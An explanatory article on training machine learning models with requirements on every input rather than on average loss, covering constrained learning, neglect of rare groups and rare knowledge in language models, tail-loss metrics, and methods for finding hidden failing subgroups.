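# Enforcing requirements on every data point rather than on average

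## Requirements on the average and requirements on every input

Developers usually train a machine learning model to minimize its average error over many examples. A model with a small average error can still make large errors on a few inputs, and those may be the ones that matter most, such as patients with a rare disease or harmful requests in unusual wording. In learning with pointwise constraints, developers instead set a limit on the error and train the model to stay within it on each input separately. Papers from 2025 and 2026 apply this approach to neural networks under names such as "feasible learning" and "everywhere learning", though the idea is decades older.

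### Models, losses and averages

A model is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$, say a photograph or a written prompt, into an output $f_\theta(x)$. Its parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. Training uses a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer $y$. For a model that assigns probabilities to possible answers, a common choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A probability of 95% gives a loss of about 0.05, and one of 0.7% gives a loss of about 5.

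The training set is a list of $n$ examples $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, each an input with its right answer. Theory treats these as random draws from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which fixes how likely every possible example is to turn up. Developers would like the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(f_\theta, z)]$ to be small, meaning the average over everything that $\mathcal{D}$ can produce, with common inputs counting for more than rare ones. Nobody knows $\mathcal{D}$, so they make do with the average over the training set:

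$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta, z_i)$$

This is average-loss training. The literature calls it empirical risk minimization (ERM), "risk" being an old word for expected loss.

The average is popular for decent reasons. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, a survey of the alternatives, acknowledge that it is intuitive, easy to analyse and easy to implement. But they object that the mean is only one property of the losses a model will incur, and minimising it guarantees nothing about the others, such as the median or the variance. For example, when one category is far more common than another, even the classifier with the lowest possible error rate can do very badly on the rarer one.

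### Objectives and requirements

An objective is a quantity that training optimizes. A requirement is a condition with a threshold that a model either meets or fails, and doing better than the threshold brings no further benefit. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) bases its framework on this distinction, because in a weighted sum of losses, a gain elsewhere can offset a failure to meet one requirement.

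Weighted sums are nevertheless a common way to impose requirements. The developer adds a penalty to the objective and minimizes $\mathbb{E}[\ell_0] + \lambda_0\,\mathbb{E}[\ell]$, where $\ell_0$ is the loss for the main task, $\ell$ is the loss for the requirement and $\lambda_0$ is a weight, chosen in advance, that sets the trade-off between them. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, point out that finding a good penalty is straightforward when the optimization problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, so that every local minimum is a global one). Neural networks give non-convex problems, where developers choose the penalty by trial and error and may never get a model that meets the requirement. Classical learning theory doesn't help much either, since its guarantees cover the sum of the main loss and the penalty, not the requirement by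 itself. Because people tend to state requirements as thresholds, it seems more natural to write them as constraints.

*Feasible Learning* (2025), by Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, drops the objective altogether. It minimizes a constant, zero, subject to a limit on the loss of every training example, so all models that meet the limit are equally acceptable. Its motivating example is a streaming platform's recommender system. The company tracks average click-through rates, but each user cares about their own recommendations, and a system with excellent averages can keep sending some users irrelevant material.

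### The two constraints side by side

Fix a threshold $c$. A developer can then write the requirement in two ways.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Average constraint | $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(f_\theta, z)] \le c$ | The mean loss over the inputs is at most $c$ |
| Pointwise constraint | $\ell(f_\theta, z) \le c$ for $\mathcal{D}$-almost every $z$ | The loss on each input is at most $c$, except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero |

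In both cases, training minimizes an average objective, $\mathbb{E}[\ell_0]$, among the models that satisfy the constraint. Chamon and colleagues study the average form of the constraint, and *Everywhere Learning* studies the pointwise form.

A constraint that holds "almost everywhere" can fail only on a set of inputs with probability zero. Suppose that $x$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that the task is to pick a single number $\theta$ as close to 1 as possible, subject to $\theta \le x$ for almost every $x$ (a problem adapted from Boero and colleagues). The constraint need not hold at exactly $x = 0$, which has probability zero. But $\theta = 0.01$ is not allowed, because it breaks the constraint for every $x$ below 0.01, which is 1% of all draws. Any positive $\theta$ fails in the same way, so the answer is $\theta = 0$. An input that turns up once in a million draws has positive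 probability, so the constraint must hold for it too. If only finitely many inputs can occur, "almost every" input means every input that can occur, and on a training set it means every example.

The same problem has a different answer under the average constraint, which allows $\theta = 0.5$ because the mean of $\theta - x$ is $\theta - 0.5$. At that value, the inequality fails on half of all draws.

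The pointwise constraint implies the average one at the same threshold: if no loss exceeds $c$, apart from a set of inputs with no weight in the average, the mean of the losses cannot exceed $c$ either. The reverse fails, and it can fail by a wide margin. Take 1,000 equally likely inputs, of which 990 have a loss of 0.05 and 10 have a loss of 5. The mean is

$$\frac{990 \times 0.05 + 10 \times 5}{1000} = \frac{49.5 + 50}{1000} = 0.0995$$

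or about 0.1. With a threshold of 0.1 the average constraint holds. The pointwise constraint fails on ten inputs, and the violation on each, the amount by which its loss exceeds the threshold, is 4.9. If these are cross-entropy losses, the model gives the right answer a probability of about 95% on most inputs and less than 1% on the other ten.

Violations under an average constraint can also be very common, as long as they are small. If 999 of 1,000 inputs have a loss of 0.1001 and the last has a loss of zero, the mean is just under 0.1, so the average constraint holds while 99.9% of the inputs violate the pointwise one. Boero and colleagues therefore reasonably object that an average constraint gives no guarantee on how often violations occur or how large they are on single inputs. A developer could try to compensate with a stricter average constraint, but it would have to be far stricter.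 One input could account for the entire total, so to keep each of 1,000 non-negative losses from exceeding 0.1, the mean would have to be at most 0.0001.

Having several requirements creates a further problem. Suppose the inputs fall into two equally common regions, A and B (prompts in two languages, say), and the model must satisfy two requirements, each with a threshold of 1.

| | Region A | Region B | Average |
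|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for requirement 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Loss for requirement 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.9 |

Both averages are 0.9, so both average constraints hold. But the model breaks requirement 2 everywhere in region A and requirement 1 everywhere in region B, so it never meets both requirements on the same input. A model with a loss of 0.95 in all four cells would have worse averages but would meet both requirements on every input.

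### Four kinds of requirement

Safety is perhaps the clearest example. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, fine-tune (further train) a language model to refuse harmful requests. They require the probability of a refusal to be at least $\varepsilon_U$ on every unsafe prompt. In the standard form, the loss is minus the refusal probability and the threshold is $-\varepsilon_U$. A second constraint keeps the refusal probability below another level on every safe prompt, since a model that refuses everything would satisfy the first constraint. The objective is to stay close to a helpful but unsafe reference model. The constraint applies to something the developers can measure, here the probability of a standard refusal, so it is only as good a safety requirement as that measure is.

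A reliability requirement uses the same loss twice. The model should have the lowest possible average loss, and in addition no input may have a loss above a maximum acceptable error $c$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[\ell_0(f_\theta, z)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_0(f_\theta, z) \le c \;\text{ for almost every } z$$

Invariance means the output should stay nearly the same when the input changes in a way that should not matter. *Everywhere Learning* mentions rotating an image before classification and changing the applicant's gender in a credit decision. If $g(x)$ is the changed input, the requirement is $\|f_\theta(g(x)) - f_\theta(x)\|^2 \le c$, which limits the squared distance between the two outputs. A lender that imposed this only on average could ignore gender for most applicants and still base a few decisions on it.

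Robustness concerns deliberate changes to inputs, such as small alterations to an image that cause a classifier to mislabel it. Chamon and colleagues handle this by letting a constraint have a different distribution from the objective, so that the objective covers ordinary inputs and the constraint covers altered ones. They limit the average loss over the altered inputs. The pointwise version would limit the loss on each altered input, which is closer to what a defender needs because an attacker searches for the alteration that works.

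### Multipliers

A multiplier is a nonnegative weight on a constraint. Constrained training methods raise it while the model violates the constraint and lower it when the model does better than the constraint requires. The penalty weight $\lambda_0$, in contrast, stays fixed at the value the developer chose.

For an average constraint, the quantity that the model's parameters should minimize is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_0(f_\theta, z) + \lambda\,(\ell(f_\theta, z) - c)\big]$$

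with one number $\lambda$ for all inputs. For a pointwise constraint it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_0(f_\theta, z) + \lambda(z)\,(\ell(f_\theta, z) - c)\big]$$

where $\lambda(z)$ is a function, with its own value at each input. Mathematicians call either expression a Lagrangian. On a training set of 1,000 examples the average constraint has one multiplier and the pointwise constraint has 1,000. An average constraint therefore amounts to a pointwise weighting in which all the weights have to be equal, a restriction that, as Hounie and colleagues note, ignores differences between inputs that may need different degrees of enforcement.

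In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, the mean loss of 0.0995 is just below the threshold of 0.1, so the single multiplier falls towards zero and the requirement stops influencing the model. With separate multipliers, the weights on the ten bad inputs keep growing as long as their losses stay above 0.1, while the other 990 weights fall to zero.

If the developer tightens the average threshold so that the single multiplier stays positive, the multiplier still gives every input's loss the same weight. Lowering each of the 990 small losses from 0.05 to 0.04 reduces the mean by as much as lowering each of the ten large losses by 0.99. If the first is easier, training may well do that and leave the ten large losses about the same.

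Multipliers are also informative once training has settled. According to *Learning Samples Importance* (Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro, 2026), the optimal multiplier at an input measures how strongly the constraint there shapes the model. A large value means that tightening the limit at that input could make the objective much worse, and a value of zero means that loosening it would not improve the objective. For neural networks these statements hold only approximately, with an error that depends on how flexible the model is.

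### An early case: the support vector machine

Requirements on every training example go back at least to the support vector machine, a method for sorting inputs into two classes. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, gave a procedure for training it, and Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, trace the underlying construction to 1965. In its original form the method looks for a flat boundary, a line in two dimensions or a hyperplane in more, with every training point on the correct side and at some distance from it. If the labels $y_i$ are $+1$ and $-1$, the problem is

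$$\min_{w,\,b}\; w\cdot w \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \;\text{ for every } i$$

The vector $w$ sets the direction of the boundary and $b$ sets its position. The gap between the two classes, measured at right angles to the boundary, is $2/|w|$, so minimizing $w \cdot w$ makes the gap as wide as possible. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest points. The objective is to make the margin wide, subject to a separate requirement for each training example.

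It has a multiplier for each example too, and most of them are typically zero. Suppose three points lie on a line, one at $-1$ with label $-1$ and two at $1$ and $5$ with label $+1$. The best boundary is at 0, with $w = 1$ and $b = 0$. The points at $-1$ and $1$ meet their constraints exactly and have positive multipliers. The point at 5 has a multiplier of zero, and moving it to 50 would not change the boundary. Points with positive multipliers are the "support vectors" that give the method its name, and Cortes and Vapnik show that they alone determine $w$. For data that a flat boundary can separate, the expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. Cortes and Vapnik found this ratio to be as low as 0.03 on a real problem.

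A single mislabelled point can defeat the strict version, which later authors call a hard margin. If the point lies deep among the points of the other class, there may be no boundary that satisfies all the constraints, and then the problem has no solution. Cortes and Vapnik wrote their 1995 paper largely to deal with this. Their method lets individual points violate their constraints but penalizes each violation.

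## Why average-loss training neglects rare and hard inputs

The support vector machine sets a requirement for every training example, whereas in average-loss training an example influences the model only through its contribution to the mean. Each small training step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the mean loss fastest, which is an average of the directions that would suit the individual examples. If 99% of the examples are of one kind, that kind supplies 99% of the terms in that average.

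Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, write the overall expected loss as a sum over groups of inputs:

$$\mathcal{R}(f_\theta) = \sum_G \pi_G\, \mathcal{R}_G(f_\theta)$$

Here $\pi_G$ is the share of inputs in group $G$, and $\mathcal{R}_G$ is the expected loss within that group. A small share doesn't hurt a group if the same parameter values work well for every group. When they don't, minimizing the average loss favors the more common group.

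### A common group and a rare group

Suppose a model has a single parameter $t$. A common group makes up 99% of the inputs and has a loss of $t^2$, which is zero at $t = 0$. A rare group makes up the other 1% and has a loss of $(t-1)^2$, which is zero at $t = 1$. The average loss is

$$0.99\,t^2 + 0.01\,(t-1)^2 = (t - 0.01)^2 + 0.0099$$

so it is smallest at $t = 0.01$. There the common loss is 0.0001, the rare loss is 0.98 and the average is 0.0099. Someone who saw only the average would think the model close to perfect.

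At $t = 0.01$ the common loss has a slope of $2t = 0.02$, and the rare loss has a slope of $2(t-1) = -1.98$. Each rare input therefore pulls on the parameter 99 times as hard as each common one. But there are 99 times as many common inputs, so the two pulls cancel and training stops.

Squared error gives the rare group a relatively large influence, because its pull grows with distance. With the absolute errors $|t|$ and $|t-1|$, the pull stays constant, and the average is smallest at $t = 0$, the same answer as without the rare group. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example in which even a 10% minority has practically no effect on the answer.

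If every loss must be at most 0.5, $t$ must be at most $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.707$ for the common loss and at least $1 - \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.293$ for the rare loss. The average rises as $t$ moves away from 0.01, so the permitted value with the lowest average is 0.293. Compared with $t = 0.01$, the rare loss falls by almost half, and the average rises about ninefold, to 0.09.

| Limit on every loss | $t$ | Common loss | Rare loss | Average loss | Total weight of the rare group |
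|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.086 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

No value of $t$ keeps both losses below 0.25, since one of them requires $t < 0.5$ and the other $t > 0.5$.

The last column comes from balancing the pulls of the two groups. If the common group keeps its total weight of 0.99 and the rare group has a total weight of $W$, the weighted sum $0.99\,t^2 + W(t-1)^2$ is smallest where $0.99\,t = W(1-t)$. Setting $t = 0.293$ gives $W \approx 0.41$. Each rare input has a weight of 1 from the objective plus a multiplier of 40, and rare inputs are 1% of the data, so their total weight is $0.01 \times 41 = 0.41$. The common inputs have a multiplier of zero, so their total weight stays at 0.99.

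A tighter limit on the average could not have done this. The average reaches its minimum of 0.0099 at $t = 0.01$, so a limit of 0.0099 or more changes nothing and a lower limit rules out every $t$. Any average limit below 0.09 also rules out the model that satisfies the pointwise requirement. Hounie and colleagues encountered this problem in practice when tightening an average constraint left the long tail of violations in place.

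The example assumes that both groups must share one value of $t$. If the model could distinguish the rare inputs and use $t = 1$ only for them, both losses could be zero, and training could minimize the average loss without sacrificing either group. A real model's performance on rare inputs therefore depends not only on how many there are but also on whether the model can handle them separately.

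### Five causes of neglect

Pointwise training works well when a model neglects inputs because they are rare, but helps only partly when the cause is limited capacity or misleading features. It cannot supply information that an input lacks, and it can make a model worse when labels are noisy.

Rarity causes the gap in the worked example. Real data show similar gaps, though seldom such large ones. Gourabathina and colleagues trained a model on the average loss using MIMIC-IV, a collection of intensive-care records in which some combinations of race and gender are scarce. The model reached 80.0% accuracy overall and 72.1% on the worst group. Separate multipliers can give scarce examples more weight, but only if those examples are in the training set. Boero and colleagues point out that a finite sample may be unlikely to include the regions with the largest multipliers.

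Some inputs are hard no matter how common they are. If a blurred photograph is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, a model can do no better than give each a probability of one half, for a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. Giving such photographs more weight in training will not bring the loss on all of them below 0.5. Other inputs are difficult but learnable, and average-loss training may neglect them because it can lower the average more easily on other inputs. Extra weight can help with these. We can't tell the two kinds apart from a high loss alone.

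Limited capacity makes the neglect of rare inputs worse. A small model cannot store everything in its training data, so minimizing the average loss means using capacity wherever it lowers that average most. Suppose, for illustration, that one more unit of capacity could lower the loss on web text by 0.02 or the loss on a set of biographies by 0.06. If biographies make up a share $r$ of the data and web text the rest, the average falls by $0.02(1-r)$ or $0.06\,r$ respectively, so the biographies get the extra capacity only when $r$ exceeds 0.25.

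Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found thresholds of this sort in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained language models with 70 million parameters on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. When the biographies made up between 10% and 25% of the mixture, the models memorized almost none of them, and accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. Longer training hardly helped, and at a share of 20%, accuracy was still near zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Randomly deleting some of the biographies while keeping their share of the mixture fixed made each remaining one appear more often, and the models then memorized more biographies in total. Higher weights on individual examples should work in a similar way, but no choice of weights will satisfy every constraint if the model lacks the capacity to store all the facts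 that the constraints cover.

Some features are reliable clues for most examples but misleading for the rest. In Waterbirds, a standard test set of bird photographs, water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. In MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions. A model that relies on these clues has a low average loss but fails on a water bird in a forest. Pointwise constraints put weight on such photographs if the training set contains any. But a model flexible enough to fit all its training data may memorize these photographs and still use the background to classify new ones.

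Average-loss training has an advantage when labels are noisy, because single examples have little effect on it. A mislabelled example has a high loss and few others like it, so its loss alone does not distinguish it from a neglected rare input. A pointwise method keeps raising the example's weight as long as the model does not fit the wrong label. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own method, which emphasizes high-loss examples, since outliers planted by an adversary can easily resemble a minority group. In a small demonstration, Boero and colleagues fitted a polynomial to noisy samples from a sine wave and found that capping the multipliers produced a smoother curve that generalized better.

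### When neglected users leave

So far the groups' shares have been fixed. When developers retrain a service on data from its own users, the shares can depend on the model, and Hashimoto and colleagues studied what happens then. In their model, users decide after each round whether to stay. If $N_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, then

$$N_k^{(t+1)} = N_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(\mathcal{R}_k^{(t)}\big) + b_k$$

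where $\mathcal{R}_k^{(t)}$ is the group's expected loss, $b_k$ is the number of newcomers, and $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises. The developer then trains the next model on the average over whoever is left. With 1,000 newcomers per group in each round, a group that keeps 95% of its users settles at 20,000, while one that keeps half settles at 2,000. Equal recruitment thus leaves the second group with 9% of the data.

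A model that starts out serving two groups equally may not keep doing so. Suppose two equally large groups sit at $-1$ and $1$, the model predicts a single number under squared error, and the fraction of users who stay is $e^{-\text{loss}}$. A prediction of 0 serves both groups equally. If chance makes one group slightly larger, the best average prediction moves towards it, so its members become more likely to stay and the other group's members more likely to leave. Each round multiplies a small imbalance by about $3/e \approx 1.1$, so it keeps growing.

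Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier for two groups that began at the same size. One straight boundary classified both groups accurately, but the best boundary for either group alone was no better than chance on the other. After about 300 rounds of average-loss training, the classifier's accuracy on one group was falling rapidly in most runs. Their alternative, a form of distributionally robust optimization, held accuracy on that group at about 80%. This method trains for the worst case over data distributions near the observed one and in effect ignores examples with low losses.

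Their test with people used text autocompletion. They trained systems on different mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, then had 1,000 crowdworkers each retype ten tweets with one of the systems and say whether they would keep using it. The robust method raised median satisfaction with African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slightly worse results for Standard-American English. The researchers used the survey answers to simulate users staying or leaving over successive rounds, because a live experiment would have been too expensive. The work therefore shows that the feedback is plausible but does not measure how common it is.

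*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a group that starts as 30% of users disappears. The two groups have target values of 1 and 0, the model is trained on squared error, and in each round the larger group's share grows by a tenth of the difference between the groups' losses. If the developer retrains on the current users every round, that share goes from 70% to 74%, 79%, 85%, 91% and then almost 100%. The paper also shows that standard robust reweighting, the kind of remedy Hashimoto and colleagues proposed, can prevent repeated retraining from converging.

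Competition between services may help. According to *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022), when users can move between several services that each retrain on their own users, the groups sort themselves among the services, with better results than under a single service. But in experiments reported in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), users kept dealing with a somewhat unfair model if they had a chance to improve their own qualifications, so high retention is weak evidence that a model treats everyone well.

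### Rare knowledge in language models

Language models learn most of what they know by minimizing their average loss at predicting text over an enormous collection of documents, so a fact that appears in few documents contributes few terms to that average. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by counting, for each quiz question, the training documents that mention both the subject (such as Dante) and the answer (Florence). As the count rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM rose from 25% to above 55%.

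Kandpal and colleagues tested whether rare questions are simply harder. Human annotators who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions and trained a second model, with 4.8 billion parameters, on the remaining data. It did much worse than the original model on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions that originally had few. The number of relevant documents in the training data therefore seems to be a cause of the gap.

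Extrapolating from BLOOM, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need over $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on rare questions. That now looks far too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models and separated two ways of failing. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer four questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions (who played at this club, and where did this band play). These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro on facts from the most and least viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages:

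| | Popular pages | Rarely viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without step-by-step reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Reasoning before answering narrowed the recall gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5. This suggests that the strongest models still miss these facts mostly because they fail to retrieve what they stored during training. Smaller models have much larger gaps in storage.

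Capacity matters again for more obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 questions, grouped into seven tiers of obscurity. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li argues that better methods can fit reasoning skills into fewer parameters, but a model has to store arbitrary facts outright, such as the year a contest began. Given a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, even the largest model could not reliably name both their research area and one real piece of their work.

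In longer answers, too, models are often less accurate about obscure subjects. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), the factual accuracy of a Llama model fell from 0.39 for well-known rivers to 0.15 for obscure ones, and from 0.48 to 0.18 for natural disasters. It hardly changed for cars (0.33 to 0.35). GPT-5 scored highest at every level of popularity.

There is less evidence on rare tasks. Gu and colleagues found the same threshold when the scarce material taught a model to calculate the slope of a line, so the effect isn't limited to memorized facts. *CoLoTa* (2025), a dataset for commonsense reasoning about obscure entities, cites earlier work in which models with strong coding skills did considerably worse on examples with infrequent labels.

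None of these studies compared average-loss training with pointwise training, so they don't show how much of the gap a constraint on each fact would close. Giving rare facts more weight would presumably help a model store them. It is less clear that the extra weight would help the model recall facts it has already stored.

Kandpal and colleagues thought the most promising remedy was retrieval, in which a search system adds relevant documents to the prompt. Adding three retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs improved their models' accuracy throughout, most of all on rare questions. But *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that dense retrievers, which match questions to passages by learned similarity, also do badly on rare entities. It cites earlier tests in which they did much worse than an older keyword method on simple questions about named entities.

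## How to find failures that an average conceals

Kandpal and colleagues found the gap on rare facts because they suspected that rarity mattered and had a way to count the relevant documents. Developers often have no such suspicion, but they can still examine the losses on individual test examples. They can record every loss, plot the losses in order of size, summarize the tail, compare known groups, search for unknown ones, and read the worst examples by hand.

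The losses should come from examples that the model did not train on. Deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out, so training losses can look fine even for kinds of input that the model will later get wrong. Storing each example's recorded label, model output and origin next to its loss also helps, because the later steps need them.

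### Sorted losses and the tail

Suppose two models have these losses on the same 20 test examples, sorted for each model from smallest to largest:

- Model A: 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.18, 0.25, 0.35, 0.80, 2.30, 3.20
- Model B: 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28, 0.30, 0.32, 0.34, 0.36, 0.38, 0.40, 0.42, 0.44, 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.54, 0.58, 0.62, 0.66

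Both lists add up to 8.00, so both models have a mean loss of 0.40.

A plot of the sorted losses is called the loss quantile curve. Let $F(u)$ be the share of losses that are at most $u$. The height of the curve at $p$, a number between 0 and 1, is then

$$F^{-1}(p) = \inf\{u : F(u) \ge p\}$$

which is the smallest value that at least a share $p$ of the losses do not exceed. At $p = 0.9$ this is the 18th of the 20 losses, 0.80 for model A and 0.58 for model B. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) also uses the name "value at risk" for this number, a term from finance.

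The area under the curve is the mean loss, so if two models have equal means, their curves must cross unless they are identical. Here model A's curve is lower for the first 17 positions and higher for the last three. With a limit of 0.7 on every loss, model A fails on three examples and model B on none. With a limit of 0.3, model A fails on four and model B on 14. Which model is better therefore depends on the limit, and comparing the means doesn't reveal this.

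Conditional value at risk (CVaR) summarizes the right-hand end of the curve. It is the mean loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of the examples:

$$\text{CVaR} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(p)\,dp$$

For the worst 10% of 20 examples, this is the mean of the two largest losses, so model A has a CVaR of $(3.20 + 2.30)/2 = 2.75$. The share need not correspond to a whole number of examples. The worst 12% of 20 is 2.4 examples, and the formula in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) then counts the third-largest loss with a weight of 0.4:

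$$\frac{3.20 + 2.30 + 0.4 \times 0.80}{2.4} = 2.425$$

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Median (10th loss) | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 90% quantile (18th loss) | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 1.38 | 0.58 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 2.75 | 0.64 |
| Largest loss | 3.20 | 0.66 |

CVaR over all the examples is the ordinary mean, as Holland and Tanabe note, and CVaR over only the single worst example is the maximum loss. Conventions for stating the level differ, but "CVaR at 95%" usually means the average loss over the worst 5% of examples. Developers can also use CVaR as a training target, but calculating it as a statistic requires only the recorded losses.

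CVaR is also an average, so it can conceal differences within the tail. It also depends on few examples. The worst 1% of a test set of 1,000 is only ten losses, so a couple of wrong labels among them can change CVaR a lot. Neither CVaR nor the curve shows what the bad examples have in common.

### Groups that developers already know about

The simplest way to find failures that an average conceals is to compute the average loss or error rate separately for each recorded group, such as each language, hospital or age band. A recent test of police software shows how much this can reveal. British police forces use face-matching software to compare a suspect's picture with the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested that software, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, for the Home Office, which published a summary in December 2025.

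According to The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025), the false-positive rate for facial recognition at one of the lower similarity thresholds was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. If 90% of the people in a test were white, 5% Asian and 5% Black, the overall rate would be only about 0.5%. The rate for Black subjects also conceals a gap between men, at 0.4%, and women, at 9.9%, so it makes sense to break results down by combinations of properties, such as race and sex, as well as by one property at a time.

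Finding a failure doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces pressed to use a system with known bias after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Police inspectors still found bias in the algorithm in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of press coverage.

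A breakdown by group covers only recorded groups, and the list can go out of date. Gourabathina and colleagues give COVID-19 as an example, because the patient groups that mattered changed with new variants, vaccination and treatment. They also prove that training for the worst of the known groups gives no direct control over a group missing from the list, and may leave that group worse off than training on average loss would.

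### Hidden groups in medical images

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studies the effects of hidden stratification, in which one label covers several subtypes that the data do not distinguish. It examines three sets of X-rays: pelvic images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, limb images (MURA), and 112,120 chest images (CXR14). Two of the results below use the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is chance).

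| Task | Measure | All cases | A subtype with good results | A subtype with poor results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Share detected | 98.1% | 100% (moderately displaced) | 90.0% (subtle) |
| Abnormal limb (MURA) | AUC | 0.91 | 0.98 (hardware, such as implants) | 0.76 (degenerative joint disease) |
| Collapsed lung (CXR14) | AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 (with a chest drain) | 0.77 (without a chest drain) |

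The chest result is the most worrying. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one. The model had apparently learned to detect the drain. It did worst on untreated patients, who had no drain and were in the most danger.

The team found these subtypes in two ways. For hips and limbs, they used a radiologist's more detailed labels for the test images to compute results for each subtype. This works only for subtypes that somebody thinks to list. For chests, a radiologist read the model's errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. That takes less work, but it depends on the reader spotting the pattern, and a rare subtype may hardly appear among the errors.

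The researchers also tried an automatic method. They grouped the positive test images by the similarity of the model's internal features and compared a group with many errors to a group with few. In the chest images, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so someone inspecting the two groups would probably have noticed the difference. The method was little use on MURA, where hardware appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

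### Searching for failing groups automatically

Researchers have since developed this idea into methods called slice discovery, where a "slice" is a group of examples that share a property. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method with three steps. First, an existing network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. A clustering algorithm then groups the images using their embeddings, their correct labels and the model's predictions together, so that images in the same cluster tend to look alike and the model tends to make the same kind of error on them. Finally, because the network embeds text in the same space, the method can search for a phrase whose embedding is close to each cluster.

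To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases, each with a known group on which the model did badly. The cause was a rare subtype, a misleading correlation or a high rate of wrong labels, and the data included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the groups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. Since Domino missed most of the groups, a search that finds none is weak evidence that none exist.

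Researchers disagree about which embedding to use. One option is to cluster by the model's own features, but training encourages a network to ignore variation that doesn't matter for the label. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that subtle differences in how a machine took an X-ray may therefore be hard to see in those features, even when they cause errors. A separate network may preserve such differences, but Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that its descriptions have no direct link to how the failing model reached its answer. Their method uses models that first predict named concepts, such as "asymmetry" in a skin lesion, and then base the diagnosis on those predictions. It clusters errors by the concepts that the model got wrong, so it only works for models of this type, which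 need concept labels for training.

### How false alarms arise

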